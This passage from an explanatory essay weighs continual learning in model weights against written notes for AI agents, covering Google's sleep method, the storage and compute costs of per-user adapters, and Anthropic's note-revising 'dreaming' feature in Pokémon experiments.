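Exact recall is even less certain. The full sleep method answered fewer than half of the SQuAD questions, and the model already knew the answers to about a third of those questions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a different model scored over 90% when given the passages as text. The comparison is rough, but the gap is very large. Hope did better than its baselines at finding one of several strings hidden in a single long input, but that is easier than recalling a string the next day without the input.

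All these results come from the developers. Google Research's post *The sleep framework* presented the work to a wider audience on 27 October 2026, though a first version had been public since September 2025. A columnist for the trade publication Search Engine Journal wrote on 19 November that nobody outside the team had replicated the results and that the post gave no figure for the computation a sleep cycle requires.

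Others have partly checked Google's work on Hope. Hugging Face's *HOPE* page describes an unofficial version with 30.6 million weights. Its developer notes that Google has released no code or weights for Hope. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) studies a related method that uses recent context to update the model's weights before clearing the KV cache. The paper supports the general idea but doesn't replicate Google's method.

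### Separate weights for a million users

A LoRA adapter of rank $r$ for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs has $r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ weights. With rank 16 on every attention and feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, that makes 41.9 million weights, or 84 MB at 16 bits each. The table compares this with other things that a service could keep for each user:

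| Kept for each user | Size | For a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 25 KB of notes | 25 KB | 25 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter | 84 MB | 84 TB |
| Feed-forward networks of 8 of the 32 layers | 2.8 GB | 2.8 PB |
| All weights | 16 GB | 16 PB |

Adapters take up over 3,000 times as much disk space as notes, but disk space is cheap. GPU memory is scarcer, and while a user is active, an adapter takes up 84 MB of it, as much as the KV cache of 640 tokens. The notes are about 5,600 tokens long, so their cache takes up 0.73 GB. An adapter that could really replace them would save GPU memory.

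Speed depends on how many users can share one copy of the model. A GPU has to read all the weights to generate a token, but one read can serve many users at once. With 64 users, it would read 16 GB of shared weights and 5.4 GB of adapters, a third more than without adapters. If each user had a full set of changed weights, the 64 sets would need more than 1 TB of memory, or 13 GPUs with 80 GB each.

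Learning takes more compute than serving. One training pass over a day's 30,000 tokens takes roughly four operations per weight and token, or about $10^{15}$ operations. At an assumed 400 trillion operations per second, that takes 2.4 seconds per user, so 28 GPUs could run the daily updates for a million users. Dreaming would multiply the compute needed, since the program writes many texts and fine-tunes a copy of the model for each one it keeps. If each update took 100 times as much compute, the service would need 2,800 GPUs.

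A provider would have to retrain the adapters for every new base model, because the old ones don't fit it. Repeating even the single pass for a year of history would take about 10,000 GPU-days and require the original text. A provider could therefore afford small adapters for many users, but probably not methods that change large parts of the model for each user.

A memory for a whole field can be much larger, since many people share it. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, train a second model as a memory and leave the main model frozen. Both read the same prompt, and the system mixes their predictions for the next token:

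$$p_{\text{final}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{model}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{memory}}$$

Memories with 1.7 billion weights raised the scores of Qwen3-14B by 18.0 points in biology, 9.0 in law and 3.0 in finance. After extra training with a fifth of the usual budget, the same memories also helped models from another family, so knowledge in weights can outlast the model it was made for. But the largest of these text collections had 4.4 billion tokens, which the developer in the example would need 400 years to produce.

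### What people do with the record

Even if a model could learn perfectly in its weights with little compute, people would still have reasons besides oversight to keep a record. If the agent connects to the wrong database, the team will want to know who chose it and when. A new colleague needs to read the project's decisions, and so does an agent from another company if the team changes providers.

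Undoing a mistake is also easier with files. A service could save each night's adapter (31 GB per user over a year) and go back to an earlier one, but going back also removes everything useful the agent has learned since. In a text file, the developer can restore a single line.

Mistakes are harder to correct after consolidation. Suppose the agent moves knowledge to its slow weights every 10,000 tokens. It chooses SQLite at token 15,000, consolidates that choice at token 20,000, and switches to PostgreSQL at token 26,000. The new choice then conflicts with the one already stored in the slow weights. The columnist for Search Engine Journal calls the time before consolidation the "consolidation window" and points out that removing a single fact afterwards is an unsolved research problem.

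Goodhart says companies trust AI partly because its weights don't change: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today." A model that keeps learning could behave differently for each user. A provider can thoroughly test one model before release, but not a million versions every night. According to Transformer's article, users could also deliberately teach such a model to be racist, and even well-meaning users might eventually make it forget its original training. If each user or team had separate weights, the damage would be limited to that user or team.

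### Whether the 2026 prediction came true

By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction had probably not come true, at least if continual learning means learning in the weights. Google has not said whether any of its products will use the sleep method. Anthropic, where Douglas works, has put its public effort into better notes. On 6 May it announced a feature called dreaming for its hosted agents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reports that the feature lets agents review recent work and pick out memories worth storing. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists dreaming as a research preview and memory as a public beta.

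Claude's dreaming revises written notes between sessions, so it has little in common with the dreaming in Google's method despite the name. Someone who counts that as continual learning could say the prediction has partly come true, since "satisfying" is a loose standard. A company might also be updating weights without having announced it.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes the basic difficulty that Claude has to decide what to remember before it knows what will come next. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on this research, describes the experiments in which two Claude models played Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written nearly a million characters in 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress.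 Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and won four badges.

Anthropic attributes Fable 5's advantage to the way it took notes, recording only what the game wouldn't show it again, such as strategies it had tried. Sonnet 3.7's notes quickly went out of date, and the model once spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move. Fable 5 is a much newer model and probably plays better regardless of its notes, so the badges don't measure the value of good notes alone.

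In another run, Claude wrote in its notes that a building was east of a mountain, when it was actually west of it. Each time Claude left the building, it thought the mountain was behind it. It fell off the same ledge three times and then walked back to the previous town. During dreaming, the model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session and corrected the error. It then crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. This is only one example, but if the program had kept only the notes, or only weights trained on them, Claude would have had no record to check the mistake against.

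### Skills in the weights, facts in files

One proposal is to store skills in the weights and facts in files. The Pokémon runs roughly fit this pattern, since Fable 5 presumably learned to judge what to write down during training, while the folder held what it had found out. Google's results on mathematics also suggest that consolidation can improve a skill. Qwen3-8B solved 79.2% of the problems from a 2024 competition after sleep training, compared with 73.8% before it and 76.4% after GRPO.

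The boundary between weights and files is less clean than the slogan suggests. Wei and colleagues found that their memories helped most on tasks that depend on knowledge, so weights can evidently hold facts, though these facts come from large collections of text and change slowly. Files can also hold skills, such as written instructions that an agent follows to prepare a release. Sorting memories by how exact, recent and private they are may work better. The choice of PostgreSQL and the access key, if it is saved at all, belong in a file, where a developer can check and delete them. General skill at planning database changes can go into the weights. The preference for one-line commit messages could go in either place, but it is easier to correct in a file.

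A long test without notes or transcripts could provide evidence against this division. An agent would update its weights every night for several months, then answer questions about exact strings and reversed decisions. If it did as well as the same model with files, and could also completely forget a chosen item, most of the technical reasons for keeping facts in files would no longer apply. The team might still want a record for itself, but the agent wouldn't need to read it.

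The division would also fail if agents could learn skills without changing their weights. Suppose two copies of a frontier model start an unfamiliar job, one fine-tuned on its daily experience and the other given only a long context and well-kept notes. If the second were just as skilled after six months, Lambert would have a strong case that agents don't need to change their weights on the job.
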